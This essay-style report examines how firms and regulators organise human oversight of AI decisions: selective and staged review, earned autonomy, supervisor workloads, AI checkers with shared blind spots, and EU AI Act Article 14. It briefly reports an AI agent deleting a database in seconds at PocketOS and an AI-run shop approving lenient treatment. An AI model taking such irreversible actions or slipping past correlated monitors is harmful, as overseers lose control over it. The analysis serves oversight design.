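In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* summarises an Axios report of 25 November, when several of them were already resisting the idea, said to be common at Anthropic, that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. The argument for doing so is that if an AI makes better decisions where lives are at stake, more people will die if a human has to decide. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The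 New York Times in February that we would really want AI to take over where lives and safety depend on the decision.

Rival executives objected to the loss of control itself. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said earlier that month that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency, control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch".

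Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. He doubts they are right, but even if they were, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also criticised "some AI CEOs" who say AI should be just a tool but don't do anything different in their products.

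All three publicly reject government by AI, but it's an open question when delegating tasks to AI amounts to letting it govern. Amodei said it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but didn't say where the limit should be. According to The Straits Times, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

If human authority matters apart from results, the veto example should also count the value people place on making the decision themselves. With an overseer who is wrong 40% of the time, the firm loses 0.6 per plan, so people who value making the decision at more than 0.6 should still keep the veto. Experiments can measure this loss, but they can't show that accepting it is wrong.

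The argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Citizens have a claim to govern themselves, but a manager has no comparable claim to set the price of a coat, and customers lose no freedom when software sets it. A decision to dismiss 500 people or close the only shop in a town is closer to governing, and those affected may want a person to answer for it even if an AI would have made the same choice.

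## Which ways of organising oversight work best, and do legal duties help?

A firm that wants a person to be accountable for its decisions still has to choose which ones that person reviews, and when. The simplest rule is to have them approve every decision, but this spreads their attention over many cases where they add nothing.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Under selective review, the AI decides the cases it will probably get right and passes the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer" when the rule for passing on cases comes from data. To set the rule, a firm takes past cases whose right answers it knows and checks that the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. Staff then decide the same cases, and the firm measures how often they are right at each level of AI confidence. It sends staff the cases at levels where they are more accurate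 than the AI by enough to justify the cost of their time, and tests this rule on new cases.

Agarwal and colleagues followed roughly these steps in a fact-checking experiment. They asked 1,501 people whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, but the AI couldn't.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees that probability is right |
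|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI only when its prediction was uncertain, so the best rule was to let people decide the cases where the AI's probability was between 33% and 69% and let the AI decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues then tested this rule against other rules with 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
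|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective review was the most accurate arrangement and took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. If a firm has to let people decide everything, the AI's advice helps, and a three-level signal like a traffic light worked as well as exact probabilities (72.5%).

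The gain from selective review shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its probabilities and decided every case, while selective review would be 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone. The best rule would still send people 13.9% of statements, but each additional correct answer would take about 35 human decisions, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o by the same method.

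These participants were members of the public judging facts that anyone could look up, so a manager who knows that a coat has a faulty zip should add more than they did. The rule also counts every error equally and never sends a person the mistakes the AI makes with confidence. A firm worried about rare, large losses should therefore also select cases for review by the size of the possible loss. If a reviewer would catch half of the AI's errors, it is worth spending up to 0.5 on a review when there is a 1% risk of losing 100, and up to 5,000 when there is a 1% risk of losing a million.

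High-stakes cases can be hard to identify in advance. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give the example of an AI summary of a police incident, which looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. Firms should also review a random sample of the cases that the rule leaves to the AI, because nothing else will show whether the AI's confidence is still justified.

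### A cheap check, then a costly one

Staged review uses a quick check to decide which outputs get a thorough one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a thorough check costs 20 per output and finds 90% of errors. Checking every output thoroughly costs 20,000 and finds 45 errors. If a quick check costs 0.5 per output and flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, the firm thoroughly checks only 135 outputs, spends 3,200 in total and finds 36 errors. Checking everything thoroughly would be worth the extra 16,800 only if missing the other nine errors would cost more than about 1,870 each.

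*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a firm that buys AI output and can't see which model produced it. The supplier might secretly use a cheaper model, so the firm pays according to quality, which is expensive to measure. In one test on existing data, the quick check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for long answers without reading them. The buyer sent short answers to human judges and paid $0.47 for each one they preferred to a reference answer. This left the buyer 14% better off than the best contract without a second stage.

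In a second experiment, on software repairs, the best contract started with three automatic tests and kept another 17 available. When tests were cheap, the other 17 were run if the code had passed all three. As tests became more expensive, they were run only if the code had failed all three, and eventually not at all.

That design suits a buyer who wants a supplier to be honest on average, but not one who fears a single disastrous bug. If only complete failures get a second look, code that looks perfect is accepted without one. Any staged review has this weakness, because work that passes the quick check never reaches the thorough one. A firm can reduce the risk by sending its most consequential outputs to the thorough check whatever the result of the quick one.

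Random inspection also saves money, but less in practice than in theory. Saig and colleagues show that a buyer could in principle keep cutting costs by inspecting less and less often and promising larger and larger payments when it does inspect. Because no real firm could promise such sums, they also study contracts in which inspection can only reduce the supplier's pay.

### Letting AI earn more authority

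Selective and staged review both take the AI's reliability as known. Under earned autonomy, a firm starts with tight limits and loosens them as the AI builds up a good record. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, expresses the AI's authority as a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

**decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × fallback**

If the software recommends a 40% markdown, the chain's standard rule gives 20% and α is 0.25, the coat is marked down by 25%. Dixon raises or lowers α according to independently validated results, and doesn't count the AI's stated confidence as proof of reliability. In simulations, this method did better than five simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that pulled every decision towards the fallback did better when the AI was persistently poor.

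A weight works for prices but not for an AI agent's all-or-nothing actions, such as deleting a database. For those, the firm can instead limit the possible loss, as the cap on markdowns does in delegation theory.

Rare errors make a record much less informative than it looks. After n decisions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 decisions. If a firm is willing to risk an expected loss of B per decision, it should cap the loss from any one decision at

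**B × n / 3**

If B is 10, the cap is 1,000 after 300 clean decisions and 10,000 after 3,000. The firm would need 300,000 clean decisions to let the AI risk a million at a time. One failure in the first 300 would reduce the cap from 1,000 to about 630.

A firm that loosens limits faster than this can do badly. Suppose it starts with a limit of 1,000 and doubles it after every 100 clean decisions, and the AI fails once in 1,000 decisions on average. The AI has a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 decisions without a failure. If it does, the limit will be above a million, so the first failure could cost more than a thousand times as much as one at the start.

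The formula also assumes that future decisions resemble past ones. A new version of the model should therefore start with a tighter limit, at least until it has passed the same tests. Good behaviour on small decisions is weak evidence that the model will behave well on large ones.

### How many AI agents can one person supervise?

Management researchers use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the idea to AI by asking how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number because it depends on how complex and critical the work is, how reliable the agents and their overseers are, and how the firm weighs cost against reliability.

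Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. If an agent works alone for W minutes and then needs a person for t minutes, one person can supervise at most

**1 + W/t**

agents. With 27 minutes of work and a three-minute check, the limit is ten. The supervisor would then have no spare minute all day, and whenever two agents finished together, one would have to wait.

The formula makes longer-running agents look easier to supervise than they are. If agents can work for 270 minutes between checks, the limit rises to 91 agents, but each three-minute check now has to cover ten times as much work. Nobody watches an agent between checks, so a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS would go unseen. One person can safely supervise that many agents only if something other than the supervisor blocks irreversible actions.

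In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred learning where the AI tended to go wrong or concentrating on borderline marks, which are both forms of selective review. The workshops were small and recorded participants' opinions, not how many errors they caught.

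### AI that checks AI

A second AI can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment with approval requests, an AI classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did. Several AI checkers together can catch almost everything, but only if they miss different things.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors. All the checkers share a blind spot that hides 50 of them, and each checker catches 95% of the rest. One checker misses about 98 errors, two together miss about 52, and ten together still miss 50. A firm that assumed the checkers' mistakes were independent would expect two of them to miss only about 10 errors.

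There is good evidence that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models that chose their wrong answers at random would agree about a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Those models are now old, and giving the same wrong answer on a test isn't quite the same as failing to catch an agent's mistake.

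People may share some of these blind spots. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. A person who reviews what an AI checker has passed therefore sees the cases that people also find hardest.

An AI checker may also be too compliant. Tomašev and colleagues warn that models trained to please and to follow instructions may not challenge a bad request, whether it comes from a person or another AI. A small misunderstanding can then pass down a chain of agents that delegate to one another. The researchers want agents to stop and question a request, or ask a person, when its context is ambiguous. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's office shop showed the same weakness when it kept approving lenient treatment.

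Giving the checker different information probably helps more than buying it from a different developer. A checker that reads only the agent's account of a deletion can repeat the agent's mistake, while one that looks up whether the database is live can catch it. An ordinary program that refuses to delete any live database would do even better, since it doesn't depend on judgement.

### What Article 14 requires

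Firms choose these arrangements, but the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists among these the systems used for recruitment, managing workers, judging creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Software that prices coats isn't on that list, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions task allocation, so software that assigns the chain's staff might be covered.

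Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Firms that use the system have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence.

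These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500, systems already in use before those dates fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to public authorities. So there is no direct evidence on whether Article 14 improves decisions, and it may not reach many existing systems for years.

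The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider that displays a warning on the screen still can't stop a bank from giving one reviewer 300 cases a day. A warning about over-reliance could also have made the fact-checkers' decisions worse, because they already used the AI's advice too little, mainly out of overconfidence in their own information.

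### Can a legal duty make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for such oversight. He found that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies call for, and that the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. A harsh or inaccurate system seems acceptable because a person makes the final decision. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on that person instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it.

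Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This seems right to me for decisions with serious consequences, although it would be slow and need tests that few agencies now run.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first half of Green's argument. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

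They would have struggled to do much better while looking at one applicant at a time. Suppose an AI recommends 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. Any single rejection can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only in the totals. Someone who compared the results for 500 men and 500 women would very probably notice it. Oversight over the loop can therefore work better against discrimination than approving each decision, provided that whoever sees the totals can change the system.

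Relins and Birks use policing to make a broader objection to human review of general-purpose AI. A reviewer can add context to a narrow system's risk score without redoing the calculation. But when an AI writes a whole analysis of a case, the reviewer has to know or work out the right analysis to find its errors, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full productivity gain and meaningful review, and they call for a pause in operational use of these systems until there are suitable ways to evaluate them.

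The argument is strongest when the AI leaves something out. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to read a file and write a summary. If an AI writes the summary and links each claim to the file, checking the links might take 15 minutes, which saves 45. But checking the links won't reveal a witness the summary omits. To find the omission, the officer might have to spend 50 minutes reading the file, which saves only 10. The conflict is smaller where checking is much easier than doing the work, as with code that has thorough tests, and there a firm can keep most of the gain.

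### Accountability and appeal

The best defence of a legal duty of oversight is ethical, and it holds even if reviewers catch few errors. Faas and colleagues note that oversight is also meant to ensure accountability and keep human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Someone refused a job or a loan may want an explanation, a chance to correct the facts and a person with the power to change the result. EU data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention in some fully automated decisions and to contest them.

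Appeals are also an efficient form of selective review, because the people affected have information that the reviewer lacks. An applicant may know, for example, that the AI has mistaken a year of parental leave for unemployment. Suppose an AI rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If half of those 50 appeal, and so do 50 of the other 950, a reviewer has 75 cases, a third of which are mistakes. That is a far better use of attention than reviewing all 1,000 cases, of which only 5% are mistakes. A reviewer who keeps finding errors is also more likely to keep looking for them.

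Appeals miss some errors. People whom an AI wrongly favours won't appeal, and those with the least time or confidence may not either. An appeal also comes too late if the harm is irreversible, so it can't replace checks before a dangerous action.

Accountability can still fall on the wrong person. The lender's reviewer with 300 proposals a day has at most 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If that reviewer approves a wrongful account freeze, the person who set the workload had more power to prevent it. Regulators could expose this by requiring employers to record how much time reviewers have, how often they overrule the AI, and how many known errors they catch in tests. When something goes wrong, both the reviewer and the customer whose account the lender froze could then cite those figures.
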